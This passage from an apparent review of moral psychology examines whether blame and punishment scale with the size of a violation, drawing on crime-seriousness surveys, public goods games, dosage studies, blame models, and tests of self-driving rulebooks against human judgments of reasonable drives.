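In the "rising" column, a larger shortfall gets a higher rating, but the ratings follow no other pattern. In the "straight line" column, every extra 10 cm adds 5 points, but doubling the shortfall from 0.1 m to 0.2 m raises the rating by only a fifth because the line starts at 20 instead of 0. Hurka's mixed view has this shape, with a fixed penalty for any violation and a further penalty for its size. Only the "doubling" column is proportional in the mathematical sense, since twice the shortfall gets twice the rating.

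Ratings from 0 to 100 can show that condemnation rises, because a higher number only has to mean "more wrong". As with Malle's ratings of norm strength, showing that it rises in a straight line also requires equal steps between ratings, and showing that it doubles requires a true zero. Researchers don't normally tell people that 60 should mean "twice as wrong as 30". The limit of 100 is also a problem, since someone who gives 70 to punching one person can't double that for punching twenty.

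Capping a rating scale can shrink the measured gap between serious and minor crimes. Before the National Survey of Crime Severity, whose results the Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985, researchers tested two rating scales. One group's scale had a maximum of 1,000, and the other group's had no upper limit. A fatal injury came out 22.5 times as serious as stealing a dollar on the limited scale and 31.1 times on the unlimited one.

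### The seriousness of crimes

The method without a limit is magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens developed to study sensations. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to crime in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), with university students, juvenile court judges and Philadelphia police officers as raters. They wanted a better crime index than the FBI's, which counted a murder and a car theft as one crime each. If the reference crime has a score of 10, for example, a rater gives 20 to a crime that seems twice as serious and 5 to one that seems half as serious.

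Because the instructions ask for ratios, the answers can test for doubling. Researchers usually fit them with a power function:

$$S = kX^b$$

Here $S$ is seriousness, $X$ is the amount of wrongdoing, and $k$ and $b$ are numbers estimated from the ratings. If the exponent $b$ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the seriousness. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, seriousness keeps rising with the amount, but more and more slowly.

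For money stolen, the trial run gave an exponent of 0.244. The average rating rose from 41.4 for a theft of $10 to 220.8 for a theft of $10,000, so a theft a thousand times larger was rated about five times as serious. With this exponent, doubling the amount stolen raises the rating by 18%, and the amount has to be 17 times as large for the crime to seem twice as serious. The limited scale gave nearly the same exponent, 0.256, presumably because even the largest theft was rated well below the scale's maximum.

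For the full survey in 1977, interviewers asked 51,623 people across the United States to rate about 25 crimes each from a set of 204, using a bicycle theft scored at 10 as the reference. The researchers rescaled the results so that stealing $1 scored 1. Stealing property from outside a building scored 1.7 if it was worth $10, 3.6 for $100, 6.9 for $1,000 and 10.9 for $10,000. These scores fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.27.

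So seriousness grows more slowly than the dollar amount. It could still be proportional to how large the loss seems, since each added dollar also seems to matter less as the sums grow. When psychologists had people judge 22 crimes and the penalties for them, seriousness grew with the square root of the prison term, so a crime that seemed twice as serious went with a sentence four times as long. If both relationships hold, stealing four times as much makes a theft seem about 1.4 times as serious and roughly doubles the prison sentence people think fits it.

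A more direct test is to ask about two offences of the same kind. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe did this with 286 people in 1974, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report. About 32% judged two offences to be exactly twice as serious as one, 48% judged them less than twice as serious, and 20% judged them more than twice as serious. In a follow-up by Wagner and Pease with 222 people, only 18% chose exactly twice and 75% chose less. Counting heads doesn't estimate the curve, an objection made in the report, but it does show that only a minority judge two offences to be exactly twice as serious as one.

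The preferred evidence here is a 1975 experiment by Wellford and Wiatrowski, in which 118 students rated events made up of several offences. Their ratings of whole events had a correlation of 0.969 with the sums of their ratings for the parts. But one event was rated 16.3 as a whole, while the ratings for its parts added up to 37.3, a gap that would matter to anyone using the totals.

Later work also found that the effect of the amount lost depends on what else happened in the crime. Gottfredson, Young and Laufer (1980) asked 159 students to rate crimes with losses from $5 to $10,000. The exponent for the loss was 0.113 for simple theft, 0.047 for robbery and 0.001 for a robbery in which the victim died. Some of this decline is an artefact of their 11-point scale, because their equation gave a fatal robbery about 10.5 before taking the loss into account, which left little room for a larger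 loss to raise the rating.

The national survey had no such ceiling, yet it shows the same pattern. When the loss rose from $10 to $1,000, the score for simple theft rose from 1.7 to 6.9, but the score for robbery at gunpoint rose only from 9.4 to 9.7. A weighted sum adds the same penalty for an extra $990 whatever the crime, so it cannot match both increases.

Injury has no comparable exponent because it has no unit like the dollar, but injuries can be ranked by severity. Intentionally injuring someone scored 8.5 if the victim needed a doctor, 11.9 if they needed a hospital and 35.6 if they died. Scores do not always rise with severity, however. Beating someone with fists scored 7.3 if the victim needed no treatment, 6.2 if they needed a doctor and 6.9 if they needed a hospital.

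Researchers repeated the scaling in Canada, Puerto Rico, Taiwan and Norway and generally found more agreement about the order of crimes than about the ratios between them. For example, male raters' scores in Taiwan correlated at 0.95 with the original American scores, but the slope relating the two was only 0.60. In 1975, Robert Figlio compared students with prison inmates and juvenile offenders and likewise found that they ranked crimes alike but spaced them differently. A designer who wants to copy human judgments can therefore rely on the ranking more than on the ratios.

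Scores also depend on how researchers describe a crime. Lynch and Danner (1993), in *Offense seriousness scaling*, warn that the method relies heavily on researchers' prior assumptions about which details to include. In the national survey, a factory that knowingly polluted a city's water scored 13.0 when the description did not mention victims, but 6.9 when it said that one person fell ill without needing treatment. People who were not told the outcome may well have imagined something worse than a mild illness.

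### Paying to punish in public goods games

Calling a crime serious costs nothing, but participants in a public goods game can spend their own money to punish one another. The experimenter also knows exactly how much less each person contributed than the others did.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but gave the group 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed. After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could assign up to 10 deduction points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target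 three. The group played ten rounds.

In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens to punish someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens, or 2.9 times as much, when the gap was 11 to 20. If the typical gap was near the middle of each range (5.5 and 15.5 tokens), the larger gap was 2.8 times the smaller one, so spending rose roughly in proportion to the gap. This rise is far steeper than the curve for stolen money.

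The ranges are wide, however, and the averages include players who spent nothing. If each punisher always spent 3 tokens, but only a third of players reacted to a small gap and nearly all reacted to a large one, the averages would look much the same, even though no individual graded their punishment. We therefore can't tell from an average whether people each punish by degree or have different thresholds for punishing.

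Economists had estimated how steeply punishment rose as contributions fell in a similar game in 1996. A player received about 0.24 more punishment points for each token they gave below the average of the other three if the groups changed every round, and about 0.42 more if the same four people stayed together. In a stable group, a player who gave 10 tokens less than that average therefore received about two more points than one who gave 5 less. These figures come from a regression that assumes a linear relationship, so they do not show whether the relationship is linear. Among players who gave more than the average, how much more they gave had no significant effect on punishment.

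Such slopes measure wrongdoing relative to what others gave, and people seem to judge it the same way. *Moral judgements in social dilemmas* reports that moral judgments of a free rider, someone who benefits without contributing, depend strongly on how others behave. Giving 5 tokens is a large shortfall if the other members each give 20, but no shortfall if they each give 5. A violation metric that counted only the 15 tokens the person kept would score the two cases the same.

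Players also punish people who have done nothing wrong. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

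Revenge is a likely motive, because players who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of benchmark. *Who Punishes* cites a reanalysis by Fu and Putterman that looked at punishment of people who gave more than the group's average, rather than more than the punisher, and found similar results.

Spending on punishment is an imperfect measure of condemnation. Some players may want to raise future contributions, some want to get even, and some may want to finish ahead. A program that learned severity from these payments alone could classify generosity as a norm violation in some cities.

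### Small and large doses of harm and impurity

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested whether the amount of wrongdoing matters equally for different kinds of wrong. They compared harms, such as violence, with "purity" violations, such as sacrilege and deviant sexual acts. They described each act at a low and a high dose, using the same pairs of words for both kinds of act. For example, one harm was punching either another person or 20 other people, and the matching purity violation was inappropriately touching either a corpse or 20 corpses. American adults recruited online rated how morally wrong each act was from 0 to 100.

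They considered three hypotheses. Dose might matter equally for both kinds of act. It might matter more for impurity, because earlier studies had found that intentions matter less there, and outcomes might matter more instead. Or it might matter less for impurity, because people treat even a trace as contaminating. For instance, people dislike the idea of wearing an unsavoury person's sweater, even after a thorough wash.

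The results fit the idea that a trace is enough. The table shows how many points the larger dose added on average.

| Study | Participants | Harm | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

In Study 1, each participant saw only one version of any act. In Study 2, each participant rated both versions, with a short typing task in between so that the two never appeared side by side. Being able to compare them did not increase the effect of dose.

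Study 3, which Rottman and Young preregistered, used new acts and very small amounts. In its scenarios, someone drew a drop or a teaspoon of a colleague's blood with a knife, or poured a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink. The difference between harm and purity shrank from about 10 points to 5 but did not disappear. Ratings of the purity violations also rose significantly with dose in all three studies.

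The effect for harm is modest too. Besides the punches, the contrasts in the first two studies included killing 2 or 50 deer while hunting and starving a goat once or frequently. Across all the harms in those studies, the larger amount raised the average rating by less than 15 points out of 100. Every contrast in Study 3 was at least tenfold, and the average increase for harm was less than 10 points. The ratings therefore support the claim that condemnation rises, but because of the scale, they can't show how far it falls short of doubling.

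The gap between harm and purity might have other explanations. People may be judging the character of someone who commits an impure act, which a single occasion is enough to reveal. Or disgust may be so strong that people stop attending to quantity. Rottman and Young's pilot study of 92 people, run partly to match the two sets of acts for severity, provides evidence against both explanations. Dose affected judgments of character about equally for harm and purity, and both kinds of act aroused similarly strong emotions.

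The problem with the wording is harder to dismiss, because using the same words for two acts doesn't guarantee the same change in the amount of wrongdoing. One pair compares giving someone a tiny or a huge bruise with building a tiny or a huge house on sacred ground. A huge bruise is clearly a worse injury, but someone who objects to any building there may not care about its size. Another pair compares a 0.001% or 0.1% trace of mercury in a medicine with making a monkey embryo's genome 0.001% or 0.1% more similar to a human's. Most people know that more mercury is more dangerous, but few could say what the genetic change would do.

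The limits of the rating scale could also have affected the results. The two sets of acts had similar average ratings, but more of the purity ratings could still have been at 0 or 100. A participant who rates a single occasion of incest at 100 can't give a higher rating to many occasions.

It is also unclear whether purity is a single thing. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* argues that researchers have defined it poorly and measured it inconsistently, applying the word to acts as different as having sex with a sibling, selling one's soul and wearing unmatched clothes. Rottman and Young chose not to match their acts for strangeness, because they regard strangeness as part of impurity. The contrast might therefore be partly between ordinary wrongs and bizarre ones. In Study 2, the acts that people rated as more impure were less sensitive to dose, as the theory predicts, but this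 correlation almost vanished in Study 3.

### Numbers of victims and protected values

The national crime survey included the same crimes with one victim and with twenty. Its scores, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics lists in full, have no upper limit, so they show the effect of the number of victims better than scores from 0 to 100 can.

| Crime | One victim | Twenty victims |
|---|---|---|
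| Bomb in a public building, victims killed | 43.9 | 72.1 |
| Bomb in a public building, victims injured but not needing treatment | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| Factory pollutes water, victims killed | 19.9 | 39.1 |
| Factory pollutes water, victims ill but not needing treatment | 6.9 | 19.7 |

A bomb that killed twenty people scored only 1.6 times as high for seriousness as one that killed one person. A bomb that injured nobody scored 24.5. The first death added 19.4 points and the other nineteen added an average of about 1.5 each, so the score did not rise linearly. The number of victims made the most difference for the mildest crime, whose score nearly tripled when twenty times as many people fell ill.

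Injuring twenty people with a bomb even scored lower than injuring one. The survey's researchers suggest this may be because nobody rated all 204 crimes, so people who rated the bombing with twenty injuries may not have had the one with a single injury to compare it with. The injuries were also so slight that most of the seriousness probably came from the bomb itself. Neither explanation works as well for the deaths. Every participant rated the bombing that killed twenty as a practice item, so those who later rated the bombing that killed one could compare the two.

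Some people may ignore quantity on principle. A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, such as the survival of a species or an ancient forest. Rottman and Young cite work on protected values by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) as an example of moral judgments that are strikingly insensitive to quantity. If someone cares only about whether a protected value was violated, they would judge destroying one forest and destroying ten the same way. A yes-or-no record would describe that person's judgment better than any violation metric.

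But a person can refuse to trade something and still think that the amount matters. Someone who would not accept any sum of money for one forest, or for ten, may still think that losing ten would be far worse. Asking whether an act is ever acceptable can't reveal this view, but it could show up if the same person had to choose between losing one forest and losing ten.

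## Why violations of equal size draw unequal blame

Suppose the hospital's one-metre rule also covers porters pushing trolleys, and five porters each pass a patient at 0.2 m. A metric based on distance scores all five violations at 0.8 m. But one porter wanted to frighten the patient, another was rushing to someone who had collapsed, and a third was looking at his phone. Anyone who knew this would blame them very differently.

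### Four kinds of moral judgment

Psychologists have measured "moral judgment" by asking whether acts are bad, forbidden, wrong or blameworthy, and have often treated these questions as interchangeable. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that each calls for a different kind of judgment.

| Judgment | What it is about | Information it uses | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation ("that's bad") | Anything, including accidents | Behaviour, outcome | 0.3–0.6 s |
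| Norm judgment ("that's forbidden") | An intentional action, usually before anyone does it | The action | Unknown |
| Wrongness judgment ("that was wrong") | An intentional action that someone has done | The action, mental states | 0.8 s |
| Blame judgment ("it's his fault") | A person's intentional or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, preventability | 1.6 s |

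In ordinary speech, people express only some of these judgments in degrees. In a billion-word collection of American English, Malle found "bad" in graded phrases such as "how bad" 216 times as often as in all-or-nothing uses. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. So a yes-or-no record fits how people talk about what a norm permits, while a violation metric is closer to how they talk about badness.

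People also apply "morally wrong" almost entirely to intentional acts. In a random sample of 100 uses of the phrase, Malle found only one that described something arguably unintentional. Blame also covers accidents, so it must depend on more than the agent's intentions. Cushman (2008) compared judgments of wrongness and blame directly and found that wrongness depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. Kupfer et al. (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their review, *Mental states*.

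Cushman also found that more harm can bring less blame. When someone tries to cause harm and fails, people judge them more leniently if the harm then happens by other means than if it never happens. So a failed poisoner would get less blame if the intended victim died in an unrelated car crash than if the victim lived.

Some studies have failed to find differences between these kinds of judgment. O'Hara and colleagues (2010), for instance, got very similar ratings whether they asked if violations were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Malle replies that such studies asked only about actions already performed and used rating scales for every question, which may have led people to answer them alike. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet done the comprehensive comparison needed to test it.

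### The path model of blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe the questions that lead an observer to blame someone. The observer notices that an event violated a norm, then asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they acted intentionally.

If the act was intentional, blame then depends on whether the agent's reasons justified it. If it was unintentional, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have foreseen and prevented it. An observer would judge the five porters roughly as follows.

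| Why the porter passed at 0.2 m | Question that settles it | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor shoved the trolley | Did the porter cause it? No | None |
| He wanted to frighten the patient | Did his reasons justify it? No | Most |
| He was rushing to someone who had collapsed | Did his reasons justify it? Yes | Little |
| He was looking at his phone | Should and could he have prevented it? Yes | Some |
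| The brakes failed without warning | Could he have prevented it? No | Little or none |

The figure of 0.8 m contains none of the information in the middle column. A more detailed log could add some of it, such as the state of the brakes, but an observer usually has to infer intentions and reasons.

The size of a violation still matters in the path model. Malle suggests that the seriousness of the violated norm gives blame a starting value, and he lists the degree of harm among the things people consider. But the model has no equation, so it doesn't predict whether a shortfall twice as large would bring twice the blame. Malle also reports that people assign blame for mental states alone, blaming someone more for wanting to break a norm than for thinking about it, and still more for intending to.

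Blame requires all this information partly because people have to defend it. Malle and colleagues point out that someone can call an act "just wrong" without being able to explain why, but it would be unacceptable to say that a man deserves blame without offering grounds. Public blame can damage a person, so others expect the blamer to cite facts about what that person did, knew or could have prevented.

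### Averaging intent and harm

The psychologist Norman Anderson looked for the kind of equation that the path model lacks. In *Moral algebra*, Hommers and Anderson argue that some moral judgments follow simple algebraic rules. They cite several studies, including four by Leon from 1976 to 1984, as evidence that people judge punishment by averaging the badness of the intent and the badness of the damage.

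Leon crossed three intents with four levels of harm, which makes twelve combinations. If one plots the judgments against harm, with a separate line for each intent, the three lines are parallel. An averaging rule produces this pattern:

$$B = \frac{w_I I + w_H H}{w_I + w_H}$$

Here $B$ is blame or deserved punishment, $I$ is how bad the intent seems, $H$ is how bad the harm seems, and $w_I$ and $w_H$ are the weights people give to each. With equal weights and invented values for $I$ and $H$, the rule gives these results.

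| Intent | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 4 | Harm 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (0) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Carelessness (4) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Malice (8) | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Raising the harm from 4 to 8 adds 2 points in every row. That doubles the blame for the accident but raises the blame for the malicious act by only a third. So under this rule, blame is proportional to harm only when intent adds no blame. If people instead multiplied intent by harm, extra harm would add the most blame for malicious acts. A designer who models blame by multiplying a violation metric by a factor for intent assumes that people judge in this second way.

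Adding intent and harm would also give parallel lines, but with averaging, learning that an act did slight harm can lower the judgment. Suppose people know that an act was malicious but know nothing about the harm, so their judgment is 8. If they then learn that it did slight harm, with a value of 1, averaging lowers the judgment to 4.5, whereas adding would raise it to 9. Averaging might explain why the factory's pollution in the national crime survey scored lower with one mild illness than with no victims mentioned.

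Parallel lines are weaker evidence for averaging than they seem, because their shape depends on the rating scale. If people multiplied intent by harm but their ratings followed the logarithm of the product, which compresses high values, the lines would also be parallel. Also, $H$ is how bad the harm seems, so even if the averaging rule is correct, blame may not rise in a straight line with dollars stolen or people hurt.

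The averaging rule also conflicts with the path model over accidents. If an agent couldn't have prevented an accident, the path model predicts little or no blame, however much harm the accident caused. Under the averaging rule, extra harm adds as much blame for an accident as for a malicious act. Both could still fit the same data if people who hear about a harmful accident assume that somebody was careless.

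### Moral luck and negligence

Philosophers speak of moral luck when people judge someone by things outside that person's control. A standard example in psychology comes from a 1989 study by Alicke and Davis. Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He fetches his gun, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man called Lawrence Drake. Garmess does and knows the same things in both versions of the story, but Drake is a burglar in one and an innocent friend of the family in the other. Average blame was 3.61 out of 10 when Drake was a burglar and 5.78 when he was a friend, and average punishment was 2.53 and 4.53 respectively.

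Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested whether people were reacting to the outcome itself or to how careless it made Garmess seem. They gave 300 people a version of the story in which Garmess had a gun or a baseball bat, and Drake was a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. Participants rated how negligent Garmess was, as well as how much blame and punishment he deserved and how wrong his act was.

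They rated Garmess as more negligent when the victim was innocent. Setting aside the other factors, Drake's identity accounted for about 19% of the variation in perceived negligence, and the choice of weapon for only 4%. Drake's identity accounted for 15% of the variation in punishment but only 4% in blame.

The victim's innocence increased blame when Garmess used the bat, but not significantly when he used the gun. Enzle and Hawkins found the reverse in 1992, and Mazzocco and colleagues found in 2004 that the victim's identity mattered with either weapon. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to rely on any one of them.

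In a second experiment, with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues sharpened the contrasts. Garmess was now either armed or unarmed, and the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed. Perceived negligence again strongly affected all three judgments, but the outcome now had a strong effect of its own on punishment. They conclude that bad outcomes increase blame and wrongness mainly by making the agent seem more negligent, while severe punishment usually requires both negligence and a bad outcome.

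An earlier study by Nobes and Martin shows how much the outcome can affect punishment. Participants judged a driver who steered through a pile of leaves that hid either sticks or two children. Only 3.1% gave her a jail sentence when she hit the sticks, but 79.8% wanted her jailed for at least several months when she hit the children. A metric that scored only her driving would give both cases the same score.

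These results partly contradict Cushman, who grouped blame with punishment, because blame here behaved more like wrongness. Nobes and colleagues think the results differ because Cushman's stories didn't say how careful the agent had been. In one of them, a woman in a sculpture class accidentally burns her partner's hand while welding, and readers could easily assume that she had taken no precautions.

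Inferring carelessness from a bad outcome is often reasonable, since careless acts cause more accidents. The inference is harder to defend in Garmess's case, because the story already describes what he knew and did, and Drake's identity adds little to that. Participants may instead have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was foreseeable. Or they may have blamed Garmess first and called him negligent to justify it, which the ratings can't rule out because they were collected together.

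Outcomes also influence blame less on average than the leaf-pile story suggests. In a 2000 review of many studies, Robbennolt found an average correlation of 0.17 between outcome severity and blame, so severity accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame.

### Comparing upwards and downwards

Blame also depends on which other violation people have just considered. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. Some participants considered a milder offence and then a worse one, and others considered them in the reverse order. In later experiments, participants saw both offences side by side and said which deserved more punishment, or which deserved less. The table shows how often participants punished both offences equally.

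| Offences compared | Moving up, or "more" | Moving down, or "less" |
|---|---|---|
| Two celebrities' sexual misconduct | 5.8% | 16.8% |
| Crimes with different numbers of victims or targets | 23.4% | 62.9% |
| Crimes that differed in kind, such as cuts or stab wounds | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| Five pairs of crimes, side by side | 34.8% | 59.9% |
| Drunk drivers who killed one or three people | 27.2% | 45.8% |
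| Twelve kinds of offence with one or three victims | 27.2% | 39.5% |

The prison sentences participants gave depended on the order in which they judged the crimes. Those who first judged the sexual assault of two children gave average sentences of 30.4 years for that crime and 38.2 years for the assault of three. Those who judged the crimes in the opposite order gave 40.9 years for three children and 38.4 for two. When the ratio is calculated for each person, the sentence for three children was 1.34 times the sentence for two in the first group and 1.10 times in the second. Sentences proportional to the number of victims would have a ratio of 1.5 in either order. No fixed function from severity to punishment can produce both observed ratios.

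The asymmetry appeared even on a scale from 1 to 11, where most people started above the midpoint and so had more room to move down. In the experiment with different numbers of victims or targets, they raised their ratings by 0.38 points on average and lowered them by 0.18. The unlimited room to go up in an open-ended answer in years therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry.

Judgments of wrongness differed much less than judgments of punishment. In the experiment with five pairs of crimes, participants called the two crimes equally wrong 77% of the time when asked which was more wrong, and 85% when asked which was less wrong. Many people evidently thought that kidnapping four children deserved more punishment than kidnapping two but was equally wrong.

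Geiser and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a fear of seeming to excuse wrongdoing. Calling one assault worse than another condemns both, but calling one less bad can sound like defending it. To test this, they asked some people how much punishment the drunk drivers would receive in court instead of how much they should receive. People reveal less about their morals when they predict a punishment than when they recommend one, and the asymmetry almost disappeared. When asked which driver would get more punishment, 12.5% predicted equal punishment, compared with 16.6% when asked which would get less, a difference that was not statistically significant.

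The asymmetry was also larger for offences that people feel they must condemn. One group rated how bad a person would have to be not to care about each of the twelve kinds of offence. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the size of the asymmetry, compared with 0.78 for harmfulness and 0.52 for intentionality. Twelve offences is a small sample, but a comparison of statistical models using all 787 participants' answers also favoured the first explanation.

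In the last experiment, observers rated the morals of someone discussing two celebrities accused of sexual assault, on a scale from 1 to 7. When asked whether the worse offender deserved more punishment, a person who said yes scored 5.51 and one who said no scored 3.58. When asked whether the milder offender deserved less, a person who said yes scored 4.42 and one who said no scored 5.16. The two questions are logically equivalent, but a yes to the second earned a lower rating, so people are right to fear that saying "less" will count against them.

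The way people ordinarily talk might explain part of this, since "less bad" can suggest "not very bad" even when morals aren't involved. Geiser and colleagues argue that the results for court predictions count against this explanation, but they accept that predictions may differ from personal judgments in other ways, such as being less subjective. Concern for one's reputation may also help explain why *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) found that the same difference in magnitude changes judgments of responsibility less for immoral acts than for moral ones.

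### Rules that are often broken and rarely enforced

Sometimes punishment for a violation depends on conduct that the rule doesn't cover. In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) study "phantom rules", which are official rules that people often break and authorities rarely enforce, such as the US rules against jaywalking and downloading music without paying.

In the first experiment, 409 people watched a player divide 5 points with someone else in each of five rounds. The rules banned fractional offers, but participants learned that earlier observers had usually let them pass. Every participant saw the player make one fractional offer and then had to declare the game valid or invalid. Declaring it invalid took away the player's points and cost the participant a bonus. The rules allowed the player to keep most of the points, but participants enforced the ban on fractions more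 often against a selfish player than against a "fair" one.

The selfish player kept an average of 3.9 points per round. The "fair" player kept only 1.3, which is much more generous than an even split. Some of the difference in blame may therefore come from leniency towards a generous player rather than a wish to punish a selfish one. A third player who kept 2.5 points on average would have helped to separate these two explanations.

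In later experiments on American laws, participants thought it more justified to punish someone for breaking a phantom rule if that person had also violated a social norm, but the norm violation made no such difference for more typical laws. The effect went away once participants' desire to punish the offender had been satisfied. Wylie and Gantman suggest that something similar happened at the 2018 US Open, when an umpire penalised Serena Williams for receiving coaching, which players often do without penalty. They think her earlier conflicts with tennis authorities may have played a part, but acknowledge other possible causes, including the umpire's strictness.

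A metric for fractional offers or jaywalking would give the same score no matter who broke the rule. But if a designer trained it on records of punishment, it could learn to score jaywalking as a worse violation when a selfish person does it.

### Biased blame and systematic revision

In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, published in 2000, this kind of bias is central to blame. On this view, people react to an event immediately, and their reaction shapes how they interpret the evidence about causes and intentions. Someone horrified by Drake's death would decide that Garmess is to blame and then find him negligent.

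*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* provides some of the most direct support for this view. In its studies, people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones. This held when they estimated monetary damage and when they had an incentive to be accurate. A desire to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect.

This is also a problem for the averaging rule, which assumes that the value of the harm doesn't depend on the intent. Suppose malice makes harms of 4 and 8 seem like 5 and 10. In the invented example, blame for a malicious act would then rise from 6.5 to 9, an increase of 2.5 instead of 2, so the lines would no longer be parallel.

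Malle defends a more favourable view of blame. In experiments he ran with Monroe, people systematically revised their judgments when they learned something new about the agent's intentions, reasons or ability to prevent an event. They needed only about 2.5 seconds and showed no detectable tendency to stick to their first judgment. If they had already made up their minds and were only looking for support, they should have resisted more, particularly when the new information excused the agent.

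But people can revise blame in the right direction and still blame someone too much. If an observer overestimates the damage, a good excuse may reduce the blame by a sensible amount from a starting point that was too high. Participants in the revision experiments are also given clear facts, whereas people outside the laboratory often have to guess. Malle accepts that there is considerable leeway in deciding what someone could have known or done, and that motives can influence how people use it. He thinks that settling the dispute would require measuring people's first reactions separately from blame and then tracking each inference that follows.

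An exact record of the distance would make it harder for an angry observer to exaggerate how close the porter with the phone came, but the observer could still exaggerate how frightened the patient was or how easily the porter could have looked up in time.

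## How well machine severity scores match human judgments

Blame depends on many things a violation metric doesn't measure, so it is fairer to test the metric by asking people a narrower question, such as which of two drives was more reasonable. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected 40,560 answers to that question from 65 people in *The Reasonable Crowd*.

### Which drive was more reasonable

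The team, mostly from the self-driving car company Motional, simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Participants watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They judged 1,682 pairs, with about 24 answers per pair. The car broke four of 14 rules on average and broke none in only about 4% of drives.

Each rule has a violation metric, and experts who had not seen the answers arranged the rules in a rulebook. To settle on one right answer per pair, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each drive a strength $s$, and the probability that a person picks drive 1 over drive 2 is

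$$\frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

They estimated each drive's strength from people's choices and counted the stronger drive in each pair as the right answer, so random guessing would be right half the time.

*ScenicRules* tests a newer rulebook on the same pairs. The rulebook sorts its rules into five ranked groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, predictability to others, and precautions. The table compares this rulebook with the older one, two methods that learned from people's choices, and the participants themselves.

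| Method | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|
| Older rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it can't compare | 78.4 ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5 |
| *ScenicRules* rulebook | 80.9 ± 1.8 |
| *ScenicRules* rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0 |
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4 |
| Median participant | 84.1 |

Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the differences in violation scores, with learned weights. It does about as well as the rulebooks, which use strict priorities, so these data give little reason to prefer either method on accuracy alone. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, does slightly better but is much harder to explain.

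The participants' 84.1% measures how often one person agrees with the pooled answer. A program can score higher, and would reach 100% if it always matched the pooled answer. *ScenicRules* attributes a significant part of its roughly 20% disagreement to the variability of human judgment. That variability can explain disagreement on close calls, but the older rulebook also made mistakes where people hardly disagreed.

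| Share of people who picked the more popular drive | Pairs | Older rulebook with tree (%) | Random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8 | 93.3 |

By these figures, about a quarter of the older rulebook's errors were on pairs where more than nine in ten people agreed, so differences of opinion can't explain those errors.

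### Where people and rulebooks disagree

In one pair of drives, one strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The older rulebook ranked the close pass as more reasonable because it uses a lexicographic order, in which even a slight violation of a higher rule, here staying on the correct side, outweighs any violation of a lower one. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the drive that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

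Other disagreements come from the metrics. In a pair of drives about clearance from pedestrians on the road, 33 of 34 people preferred the drive with the larger violation score, because the car in the other drive was going much faster. The required clearance grew with speed, but evidently not enough. In one drive of another pair, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians who were off the road. All 14 people preferred the drive in which the car stayed in its lane, which suggests that the required distance was too large.

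*ScenicRules* describes a scene in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Its rulebook ranks swerving away to restore the clearance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. So people consider responsibility even when asked about reasonable driving rather than blame. A clearance metric could allow for this by scoring only the part of the shortfall that the car's movement causes.

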